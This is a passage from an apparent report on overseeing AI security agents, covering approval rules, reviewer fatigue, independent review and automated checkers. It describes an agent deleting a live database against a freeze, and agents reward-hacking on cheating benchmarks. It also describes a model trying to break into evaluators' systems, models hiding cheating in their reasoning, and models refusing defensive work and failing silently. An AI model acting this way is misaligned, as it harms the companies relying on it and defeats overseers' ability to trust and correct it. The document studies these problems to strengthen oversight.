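Some actions fit two rows. For example, an action with serious consequences that nobody can verify qualifies for both approval and advice only. The second row lets an agent take an urgent action that nobody can undo if it can be verified, although elsewhere Ghanem makes reversibility the defining property of actions in that row. The stricter reading is safer in both cases. Ghanem's paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that companies following the rule have fewer incidents, but the rule makes them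 state why they trust an agent with a particular action.

### The action envelope

An action envelope is the set of actions, approved in advance by a responsible person, that the agent may take without asking, along with limits on those actions. For example, the head of a SOC might let the agent isolate up to five staff laptops an hour, but no servers, and no payroll laptops in the last two working days of the month. The agent acts at full speed inside the envelope. Any other action needs approval first, and if there is no time to get it, Ghanem says the agent should not be able to take that action.

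The envelope moves the human decision to a time when nobody is in a hurry. A practical procedure for drawing one up has six steps:

1. List specific actions. "Respond to incidents" is too broad to assess, while "cut a staff laptop off the network" is about right.
2. Assess each action on the five criteria, using the worst plausible mistake rather than the average one.
3. If an action does badly, divide it into safer and riskier cases, or look for a milder action that achieves most of the same benefit.
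4. Work out the highest level of autonomy the criteria allow, then start lower. ISACA's *Autonomous red vs blue teaming* recommends a read-only phase before a system takes any action.
5. Enforce the limits through the agent's permissions, not just its instructions.
6. Repeat the assessment whenever the model, its tools or the network changes.

Ghanem describes a 2025 incident that shows why permissions matter. A coding agent deleted a company's live database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. A stored snapshot allowed the data to be recovered. In response, the vendor separated test data from live data, improved the ability to undo changes and added a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. All three measures protect the data even if the agent ignores an instruction.

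### Four actions assessed

The ratings below are judgements for an ordinary company. A hospital might rate the same actions quite differently.

| | Close a phishing report | Isolate a laptop | Disable an administrator's account | Patch a production server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a mistake | Possibly a missed attack | One person can't work | Repairs and automatic jobs may stop | Customers may lose the service |
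| Reversibility | Easy to reopen, but the harm may remain | Minutes | Minutes, if another administrator can log in | Good only with a tested way back |
| Time available | Usually hours | Often minutes | Often minutes | Usually days |
| Verifiability | Partial | Partial | Good, if the administrator answers the phone | Good, with automated tests |
| Adversarial exposure | High | Moderate | High | Lower |
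| Setting | Envelope for simple cases, a person for the rest | Envelope | Approval, with a brief suspension in the envelope | Envelope with tests and rollback, otherwise approval |

Wrongly closing a phishing report can cause harm that reopening it doesn't undo. Anyone can reopen the report with a click, but nobody will without a reason to doubt the decision, and by then an employee may have typed a password into a fake page. The agent is also highly exposed to manipulation, because the attacker wrote the email it is judging.

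It therefore helps to divide the reports between the agent and analysts. The agent might close reports about newsletters whose sender passes technical checks and whose links lead only to sites the company already uses. Analysts would handle reports about emails that ask for passwords or payments. A good test result isn't enough to justify leaving every report to the agent. Microsoft's agent made no mistakes on the 93 real emails in its trial, but an agent with a true error rate of 3% would do the same in about one in 17 such trials.

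Isolating a laptop suits an envelope much better. The harm from a mistake is small and visible, since the employee will complain, and delay can be expensive. The agent should isolate at once if the expected damage from waiting exceeds the expected cost of a needless isolation, which happens when

p > W ÷ (W + D)

where p is the chance that the attack is real, W is the cost of a needless isolation and D is the extra damage if the agent waits for a person. If a needless isolation costs £200 and waiting for review during a real attack costs £20,000, the threshold is only about 1%. If the machine is a production server and a needless isolation costs £50,000, the threshold is 71%. This assumes that the reviewer would always decide correctly, so the true thresholds are somewhat lower.

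The agent still needs a limit on how many laptops it can isolate. Without one, an attacker who learned what triggers isolation could make the agent shut down a whole office. Automatic expiry works well for blocked internet addresses but is unsuitable for isolated laptops, because it could put a stolen laptop back on the network while the thief still has it.

An administrator's account is a harder case, because leaving it active and disabling it can both be disastrous. A thief with an administrator's password can switch off the company's defences in minutes. But attackers can also fake suspicious logins so that the agent locks out the people who could stop them. A disabled account is easy to re-enable only if someone else with the necessary rights can still log in.

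Mohsin and colleagues require human approval for actions on privileged accounts, which seems right for disabling an account outright. The agent could be allowed to take milder steps without approval, such as ending the account's current sessions and suspending its rights for 15 minutes while an analyst phones the administrator. The agent should never be able to suspend every administrator, and the company should keep an emergency account that the agent can't act on.

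Patching a server has the largest consequences of the four in ordinary use, but it is also the easiest to verify. Automated tests can show whether the server still works, and a separate scanner can confirm that the flaw is gone. AI systems have become good at this work. Ghanem reports that in a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for most of them.

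Ghanem would let an agent install its own patches if it tries them on a few machines first, fixed tests pass and the system can restore the old version automatically. Otherwise, a person should approve each patch. Restoring the old version may not recover orders lost in the meantime or undo changes to a database, so the company needs to test the whole recovery. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, goes further and proposes that commanders authorise patches in advance so that they can go live instantly under threat. This proposal relies on mathematical proofs that a patch works. Such proofs are strong evidence, but they cover only the properties that somebody specified.

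### Approving an aim instead of each step

If an agent also sets its own goals, its supervisor approves only an aim, such as reducing the danger from stolen passwords. The supervisor then asks whether the aim is right, how anyone would know that the agent had failed, and what the agent might sacrifice to achieve the aim, rather than whether the evidence justifies locking an employee's account.

These decisions are rare, and people can make them when no alarm is sounding, so they may get more thought than the five-hundredth approval of a shift. But a mistaken goal affects every case the agent handles, and the effects may take weeks to show. Automated checks may not catch the mistake because, as Ghanem points out, they compare the work with a stated requirement and can't detect that the requirement itself is wrong.

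An action envelope doesn't fully solve this problem either. It may be acceptable for the agent to close one harmless alert but not 2,000 in ten minutes, so the envelope needs limits on totals as well as on single actions. An envelope also can't stop the agent from neglecting important work, because neglect involves no restricted action.

An agent can also meet a measurable goal by doing bad work. Suppose a SOC has 2,000 open alerts on Monday, two of which are real attacks, and tells its agent to reduce the number. A careful agent investigates 1,200 by Friday, finds both attacks and leaves 800 alerts open. A careless one closes all 2,000 in a minute and misses both attacks. An agent could also lower the count by weakening the rules that generate alerts.

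A better aim might be to find attacks sooner. That is harder to measure, so the supervisor would still need a measure such as the number of open alerts. The supervisor should pair it with one that gets worse when the agent cuts corners, such as the share of sampled closures that an analyst overturns. The agent should not be able to change the detection rules or its own measures of success. It should be able to leave an alert unresolved without this counting as a failure, because otherwise it has a reason to invent an answer.

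### Agents that cheat or quietly fail

Current agents sometimes satisfy the literal wording of a task by improper means, a problem known as reward hacking. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, according to Gray Swan.

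In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent did free up space, just as the careless agent in the SOC did reduce the number of open alerts.

The models differ widely, so the choice of model matters a great deal. A company shouldn't assume it will see a rate of 0.8% in its own SOC, because the scenarios may offer more or fewer tempting shortcuts than routine work does. Even at a low rate, an agent that handles thousands of tasks a day could cheat quite often.

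The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, found similar behaviour in hacking exercises. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating tried it at least some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. These models are older than the best ones in Gray Swan's test, and the exercises involved attack rather than defence.

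In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. A defensive agent may also receive goals it can't meet, such as closing every alert by the end of a shift when some records are missing, so it needs a way to stop and report that it can't meet them.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. A supervisor who has approved an aim therefore needs evidence from outside the agent, such as the records it changed.

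An agent may also fail because its model refuses to do part of the work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students had sent to language models while defending computers in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting unusably vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about securing systems and 34.3% about analysing malware, but none about analysing logs. Refusals were more common when requests contained words such as "exploit", and when students said they had permission. When the researchers removed the statements of permission from those requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

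Campbell and colleagues infer that an agent could fail silently, leaving a system exposed while reporting the task complete. If refusals of different tasks were independent, an agent built on the models they tested would be refused at least once in about 63% of incidents that required it to analyse malware and then secure a system. But the models date from 2024, and the study tested single requests from people, not agents. A modern agent might be refused less often, rephrase its request or report the problem. The study is a good reason to test for silent failures before deployment, but it doesn't show how often such failures happen now.

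The company can have a separate scanner confirm that a server has its new settings, and treat a missing result as a failure. This check costs little and catches refusals and cheating by the agent as well as ordinary software faults.

### How fast the agent needs to be

Kott argues that people should rarely intervene in a defence agent's live decisions, and compares the agent to a self-driving car. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the passenger could grab the wheel, but would probably do worse than the car because they have driven less since buying it. Kott thinks a human defender is even less likely to improve on the agent's decision, because people can't follow the volume and speed of events on a network. He argues that supervisors should instead watch how the agent behaves over time and change its goals, criteria and constraints while it keeps running.

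Some vendors want to remove approvals more broadly. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues that defenders should now take AI "off the leash" so that they can fix threats at machine speed. Aubley heads the security company Sevii, which has a commercial interest in the argument, but approvals do limit speed. According to The Cipher Brief's *The limits of human oversight at machine speed*, a process with a person at the decision step runs at human speed however fast the software is. If an agent investigates for one minute and then waits 20 minutes for approval, making it ten times faster saves only 54 seconds. The article nevertheless argues that people should make most of the important decisions.

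An article in SecurityWeek warns that a fully autonomous system acts on its own earlier outputs, so bad data can spread through a chain of decisions if nobody intervenes. For example, an agent might wrongly conclude that a stolen laptop is safe, then treat every later login from it as normal.

Kott's analogy of a passenger grabbing the wheel is convincing for decisions made in seconds, especially on vehicles that have lost contact with their operators. It is weaker for an office, where an analyst with an hour to review a server patch may know that the server processes the payroll that night.

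Ghanem proposes letting reversible actions run at machine speed and making irreversible ones wait. This resolves most of the dispute, because many urgent actions can be temporary. The agent can cut off a suspect server immediately and leave the decision to erase it to a person. The dispute remains where only an irreversible action would be fast enough. Barring the agent from such actions will occasionally let an attack succeed, but allowing them means that a wrong verdict, or an attacker who knows how to trigger them, can destroy the company's own systems. For most companies the restriction seems justified, as long as a temporary action is available and people have tested that they can undo it.

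### What security staff prefer

Security leaders reason in much the same way. For *Navigating Autonomy* (2024), Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts, mostly experienced managers, from 23 organisations. When deciding how much autonomy to give AI, the experts weighed its suitability for the task, their trust in it, the urgency, the possible damage and whether people could reverse the action. If an attack would be costly and the response reversible, they preferred to let the AI act too soon and undo the action later.

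The experts accepted full automation for continuous monitoring and routine tasks with little impact. They would let AI configure firewalls as long as it told them afterwards. They wanted to approve each action taken in response to a major incident, including isolating machines and patching. That is stricter than Ghanem's rule, though the experts were thinking of serious cases with wide effects. They found it hard to say which tasks the AI should go ahead with unless a person objects.

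The experts gave the distribution and checking of user privileges as an example of work to automate fully, which looks doubtful because an attacker who could influence that process could gain access to almost anything. The interviews took place between November 2023 and January 2024, when the use of AI was still hypothetical for most of the experts' daily tasks, so their views may have changed with experience.

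The agent's autonomy could also vary during an incident. *Adapt and Overcome* gave 103 participants ten short scenarios about an AI teammate in incident response, then interviewed 22 of them. The results suggest setting autonomy for each phase of work according to how predictable the phase is and how closely it follows a formal process. This fits an action envelope, which covers predictable actions best. But with changing settings, analysts could lose track of which one is in force and assume the agent will ask when it won't. The participants also judged imagined teammates, so the study measures what people think would work.

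Analysts may not want to share work with automation. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response and found that the analysts preferred work to be either entirely human or fully automated. They may therefore particularly dislike having to approve an AI's actions, although that was the most common arrangement in Darktrace's survey.

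The analysts' preference is understandable, since approving an agent's work leaves them responsible for an investigation they didn't do. Setting autonomy separately for each action could satisfy much of this preference. The agent would handle simple, reversible actions alone, people would do difficult investigations entirely themselves, and analysts would approve only the few actions that need approval. But analysts' preferences aren't evidence that full automation is safe, because they might be glad to stop seeing phishing reports even if the agent wrongly closed some of them.

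## Arranging human review so that people still check

Asking an analyst to approve each of the agent's actions is the most common form of oversight, and probably the one that wears out attention fastest. A SOC is likely to catch more if analysts investigate the cases the agent flags and a random sample of those it has closed, without seeing its verdict on the sample. Much of the evidence comes from studies of people supervising coding agents or judging pictures of food, so the details are less certain than the general conclusion.

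### Four places to put a reviewer

Whether anyone notices the wrongly closed alert about Dana's laptop depends on how the SOC arranges human review. If an analyst must approve every action, they get the request to close the alert at 22:12, with the agent's summary attached. If analysts review only flagged cases, nobody sees the alert, because the agent classified the login as harmless. If they review a random 5% of closures, there is a 5% chance that someone sees it, probably the next morning. In independent review, an analyst gets the login records without the agent's verdict and has to work out whether Dana is in Lisbon.

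| Arrangement | Attention it demands | Usual failure | What a manager can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Constant, whenever the agent asks | People approve without reading | Approvals within seconds and almost no rejections |
| Flagged cases only | Concentrated on a short queue with many real attacks | Attacks that the agent clears get through | Nothing, until an employee complains or damage appears |
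| Random sample of closures | A careful look at a few cases | Reviewers skim, because nearly every case is harmless | Reviewers stop overturning closures |
| Independent review | A full investigation of each case | Reviewers raise many false alarms, or learn the verdict beforehand | Disagreements between reviewer and agent |

Most of these signs are ambiguous, because an excellent agent would also produce almost no rejections or overturned closures. Disagreements in independent review are more useful, because each one is a specific case that a third person can settle. But they don't reveal mistakes that the reviewer and the agent both make.

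A SOC can combine sampling with independent review by giving analysts a random sample of cases to assess before they see the agent's conclusions.

### A thousand reported emails

The Microsoft phishing trial provides enough figures to compare ways of handling the emails an agent clears. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 200 are malicious. The agent flags 160 of the malicious emails and 40 harmless ones. It clears the other 800, of which 40 are malicious and 760 are harmless.

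In the trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict caught 54% of the attacks it had cleared and raised false alarms on 14% of the harmless emails it had cleared. Analysts without the agent caught 83% and raised false alarms on 35%. The last column uses the trial's working times, assuming they are in minutes.

| Review of the 800 cleared emails | Attacks caught (of 40) | False alarms (of 760) | Analysts' time |
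|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | None |
| Reviewers see the verdict | 22 | 106 | About 25 hours |
| Reviewers don't see the verdict | 33 | 266 | About 32 hours |

Bono concludes that analysts should not read the emails the agent has cleared, because they usually agree with the agent and the reading takes time. The figures partly support this. Reading the 200 flagged emails would take about nine hours and find about 141 attacks, or 16 an hour, while reading the cleared emails would find fewer than one an hour. The trial's scoring also favours skipping the cleared emails, since it gives four points for each attack caught and deducts one for each false alarm. Catching 22 attacks would earn fewer than 90 points, and 106 false alarms would lose 106.

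The analysts probably agreed with the agent so often because they had seen its verdict. Bono's result is therefore a good argument against giving people emails already labelled harmless, but a much weaker one against letting them judge the same emails without the label.

Independent reviewers would catch about 12 more attacks than reviewers who see the verdict, but they would also raise about 160 more false alarms. Leaving aside the extra seven hours, independent review is worthwhile if a missed attack does more harm than about 14 false alarms, as it often does. However, few SOCs can spare 32 hours for each 1,000 reports.

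Reviewing a random tenth of the pile is more manageable. Those 80 emails would take about three hours and contain about four attacks, of which independent reviewers would catch about three while raising 27 false alarms. A second analyst would then have to check the 30 flagged emails. Sampling would stop few attacks, since about 37 would still get through. It is mainly useful for showing the SOC that roughly one cleared email in 20 is an attack. The SOC can then look for what the missed emails have in common, reopen similar ones and take that kind of email out of the action envelope.

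All of this depends on several assumptions:

- The agent finds 80% of attacks, and 20% of reports are malicious. Bono chose these figures to be pessimistic.
- The catch rates are accurate. Each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email, so the 22 could plausibly be anything from 16 to 27, and the 33 anything from 29 to 37.
- People catch attacks as well when they are rare. The analysts without the agent worked on queues that were 20% malicious, while only 5% of the cleared pile is, so they would probably catch fewer than 33.
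- Real misses are no harder to spot than the ones Bono constructed, which is doubtful.
- Reviewers don't guess the verdict. An analyst who knows that every email comes from the cleared pile has in effect seen it. The SOC can prevent this by mixing in some flagged emails.

Judging by the trial's d′ figures, hiding the verdict makes analysts more suspicious rather than more perceptive. A SOC might get the same benefit by persuading reviewers who see the verdict to be more suspicious, but the trial didn't test that.

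### Why people stop reading approval requests

The more often people encounter something without consequences, the less they respond to it. Psychologists call this habituation, and it happens without people deciding to stop paying attention. In approval fatigue, a related problem, people who face a long series of permission requests start granting them just to get on with their work.

An early study of browser warnings, *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People clicked past between 9% and 23% of malware and phishing warnings, depending on the browser and the type of warning. When warned that a connection might not be secure, they clicked past 33% of the warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

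These people did heed some warnings. The malware and phishing warnings were nearly always right, while many of the connection warnings came from harmless but misconfigured sites. Firefox also remembered when a user had accepted a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit, and Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to more frequent warnings. A good agent's approval requests are frequent and nearly always for harmless actions, and both features are associated with being ignored.

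The figures for current agents are worse. Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software and can ask permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That could be close to the right rate, since most commands are safe. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

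Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Some of the fall from 17% to 5% may also have occurred because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. Even so, the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction to become a rate that anyone could rely on.

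The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A user who rejects a plan may just have wanted something different, but has at least read it. This suggests asking analysts to make a few substantial decisions, such as whether to isolate a whole department to contain an attack, instead of dozens of small ones.

Some people switch approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and linked 105 of them to weaknesses in user review. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was too obscure to judge (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it lets any code inside the script run.

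Reviewers may also become less thorough over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. In the same projects, approvals of human-written code fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall.

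Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Reviewers also have less to comment on when they approve code, so the two trends are not independent evidence. The approval rate was still only 42.4%. Reading code seems to keep people more involved than answering permission requests does.

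Letting people make rules in advance, as an action envelope does, is a possible remedy, but in one test it worked less well than having them approve each action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of the seven, while people who first set rules for categories such as spending money or deleting things let through about 60%.

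The rules did badly because most of them postponed the decision. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent later asked, they usually approved the request. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 when asked. An action envelope drawn up by the head of a SOC should do better if it explicitly forbids the actions the agent must never take, but one that refers most actions to an analyst will have the same problem.

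For the same reason, a long run of approvals is poor evidence that an agent deserves more autonomy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

If seeing the verdict distorts people's judgement, they could judge before seeing it. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people before they can accept an answer automatically. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 online workers to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictured meals. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others, depending on their group, had to choose an answer first,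 wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

When the AI was wrong, participants followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The experiment found no difference in effectiveness between judging first, waiting and clicking.

Forcing helped less than those figures suggest. On the questions the AI got wrong, people using the AI got 27% right with forcing and 8% without it, but people who had no AI got 49% right. Across all the questions, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. It could still be worthwhile in a SOC, where the agent's rare mistakes can matter much more than its many correct answers.

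Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five doctors made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and six worked alongside the AI from the start. The doctors who diagnosed first agreed with the AI more in the end. Eleven doctors are too few for a firm conclusion, and they may have been right to agree. But making people judge first doesn't guarantee that their final answer is independent if they can change it after seeing the AI's.

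*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists and recommends making AI help as undisruptive as possible. This is nearly the opposite of forcing and may suit tasks where people ignore good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

A stricter method is to record the person's first judgement and, if it disagrees with the AI's, give the case to somebody else. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested this on 10 existing datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and judgements of whether videos were fake. One person and an AI judged each case separately, and if they disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer decided. The researchers simulated these teams by combining answers people had already given. In all 10 datasets, the method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points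 overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

However, when the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than showing people the advice. It did better overall only because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The same cases were often difficult for both people and the AI, so the second person sided with the AI's wrong answer about half the time.

A second independent review looks more favourable on the Microsoft figures. If one analyst judges the 800 cleared emails and a second independently judges those that the first calls malicious, both would recognise about 28 of the 40 attacks (0.83 × 0.83 × 40). Both would wrongly flag only about 93 of the 760 harmless emails (0.35 × 0.35 × 760). This arrangement would catch more attacks and raise fewer false alarms than using reviewers who see the verdict, but it would take about 43 hours instead of 25.

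This calculation assumes that the two analysts' mistakes are unrelated. A harmless email that looks suspicious to one analyst will often look suspicious to another, so there would probably be more than 93 false alarms. The calculation also assumes that analysts recognise attacks the agent missed as easily as other attacks. In Berger and colleagues' data, people did badly on the cases the AI got wrong. If the same is true of phishing, most of the advantage disappears. A SOC should therefore find out how well its analysts recognise attacks its own agent has missed before paying for a second reviewer.

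### Easier checking and better friction

Explanations can make people more willing to accept an AI's wrong answer. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without it.

Many agents' explanations fail that test. In one example from Bono, the agent clears an email because its sender, branding and unsubscribe options fit a professional newsletter. It notes that the company has never heard from the sender and that the domain's reputation is unknown, but says these facts alone don't make the email malicious. To check that conclusion, an analyst would have to investigate the email again. If each claim linked to the relevant header or record, the analyst could check several in a minute.

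The agent could also show its evidence without a verdict, so that the analyst has to reach their own conclusion. For the newsletter, the display would begin with the two awkward facts and list anything the agent had failed to look up. For Dana's login, it would show that her phone was in Leeds five minutes earlier and that nobody had confirmed where the laptop was.

This idea is sensible but has little direct evidence. The closest test is probably *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment that split AI advice into parts. Splitting the advice changed how often participants followed it, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of those. Making analysts more sceptical of everything is easy but mostly produces more false alarms, so the agent's display has to help them recognise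 which cases to doubt.

Adding friction to make people stop and think can help or harm, depending on which action it slows. In the annotation experiment from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people corrected the AI less often when doing so took extra effort. If closing an alert takes one click and reopening it takes a written justification, the SOC gives its analysts an incentive to agree with the agent. Closing and reopening should take similar effort, though for high-stakes closures, agreeing might reasonably take more. For example, the SOC could require the analyst to select the record that best supports the closure.

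Extra clicks alone don't seem to do much. In Akhawe and Felt's data, Firefox users could dismiss a malware or phishing warning with one click and did so about a tenth of the time, while Chrome users needed two clicks and dismissed about a quarter. Connection warnings showed the opposite pattern, with Firefox requiring three clicks to Chrome's one and its users getting past the warning less often. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective forcing designs frustrating or cumbersome, and a frustrated analyst may find a way round them. It makes sense to keep friction for the few closures where a mistake would do serious harm.

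Of the experiments described here, only Bono's used security analysts. It came close to testing independent review, but it did not test any of these remedies directly. The evidence on forcing designs, explanations and divided advice comes from studies of other groups, such as online workers and doctors. A SOC that adopts one of these remedies should treat it as an experiment and measure whether its own analysts catch more mistakes.

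### Using a second model as the checker

A SOC might have a model check the agent's work, since a model doesn't get bored. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, an automated checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%), and its performance did not fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected only six that it had allowed. Adding the testers' reviews to the checker's would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%. Having people also approve every action adds almost nothing if they have stopped reading.

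Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier evaluation with worse results, in which a checker missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When the checker missed an action, it had usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

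False alarms limit how strict such a checker can be. A quick first pass missed 6.6% of the excessive actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second look at the blocked actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic says the checker is no replacement for careful human review of important systems. Its comparison of the checker with hurried testers doesn't contradict that, because very few of the testers reviewed carefully.

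Anthropic shows the checker only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It hides the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the checker to approve an action. This applies independent review to a model, and removing the explanations improved the checker's results.

Evidence from October 2026 suggests that hiding them matters in security too. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models pieces of code to check for flaws, along with notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes contained a false assurance, such as that the code checks a number before using it. Others contained a false alarm that such a check was missing. The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

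Models found a smaller share of real flaws when given false assurances than when given true notes about the same code, by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. One model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. The analysts in Microsoft's trial showed the same asymmetry.

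The model did better when Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, refuting 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Its main problem, like a complacent analyst's, was that it hadn't checked.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% in the first test, but the gain was smaller and not statistically significant in a repeat on new code. It worked better to add a separate step in which the model checked every claim against the code, then show it which claims had failed before it judged the code as a whole. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

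These were short pieces of code with invented notes, so the figures may not apply to alerts. The danger is probably greater for alerts, though, because closing one already implies that the activity was harmless. If the checker reads in the agent's summary that Dana confirmed the login, it may accept the claim without verifying it. The checker should work from the original records, without seeing the agent's verdict, and verify each claim in a separate step. It would then have a reasonable chance of flagging that Dana's phone was in Leeds.

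People can then concentrate on cases where the two models disagree. Disagreement is a better flag, but people still review only flagged cases, so no one sees an attack that both models clear. Analysts therefore still need to investigate a random sample of the cases that both models cleared, without being able to tell which of their cases come from that sample.

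## Testing whether reviewers catch the agent's errors

A SOC can test whether its analysts catch the agent's errors by planting known errors, called seeded errors, and counting how many the analysts reject. Figures the SOC already collects, such as how often analysts approve the agent's proposals, can't show this. Seeded errors are a much better test, though they probably make reviewers look more careful than they are.

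### Approval rates, trust scores and times

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether analysts catch the agent's errors. If they approve 98% of its proposals, the agent could be wrong 2% of the time and the analysts could be catching every error, or it could be wrong 10% of the time and they could be catching only a fifth. An analyst who rejected every fiftieth proposal without reading any of them would also approve 98%.

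Ghanem suggests comparing the agent's measured error rate with how often people override it. If the agent is wrong in 2% of cases, an analyst who never overrides it is not reviewing its work. But an analyst who simply rejects every fiftieth proposal would match the error rate and go undetected, because the comparison counts rejections whether or not they were right.

Trust questionnaires measure an attitude, and people don't always act on their attitudes. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour and notes that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. An analyst who distrusts the agent may still approve its decisions to close alerts because 200 are waiting. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured how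 people used AI advice, and argues that trust scores don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. In Cain's experiment with intrusion detectors, the students who checked less even reported less trust.

The time analysts take is not a much better measure. In the Microsoft phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent nearly as long on their emails as the control group, even though they missed far more of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. Very short times are more informative, since nobody can read three log records in two seconds, but long times prove little because the analyst may have stepped away with the alert open.

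### Catch rate and wrongful override rate

Two rates describe a reviewer's decisions much better:

catch rate = wrong outputs rejected ÷ wrong outputs reviewed

wrongful override rate = correct outputs rejected ÷ correct outputs reviewed

A low catch rate indicates over-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis define as accepting incorrect advice. A high wrongful override rate indicates under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice. The two rates should be read together, because an analyst who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but also overrides all the correct advice.

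One analyst might catch 80% of the agent's wrong outputs but override 40% of its correct ones, while a colleague catches 55% and overrides 5%. The first analyst catches more errors, but the colleague is better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, with a d′ of about 1.8 compared with 1.1. The colleague mainly needs to be more suspicious, and a change of instructions might be enough. The first analyst is already suspicious and needs training or clearer evidence. Until then, the company may still prefer the first analyst if missed attacks are very expensive.

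A SOC should calculate the catch rate separately for false negatives and false positives. A combined rate could look good because reviewers reject most false alarms, even if they often fail to notice attacks the agent missed.

Logging which evidence the analyst opened before deciding also helps to tell complacency from automation bias. However, an analyst who opened the right record and still accepted a wrong verdict may simply have misunderstood the record.

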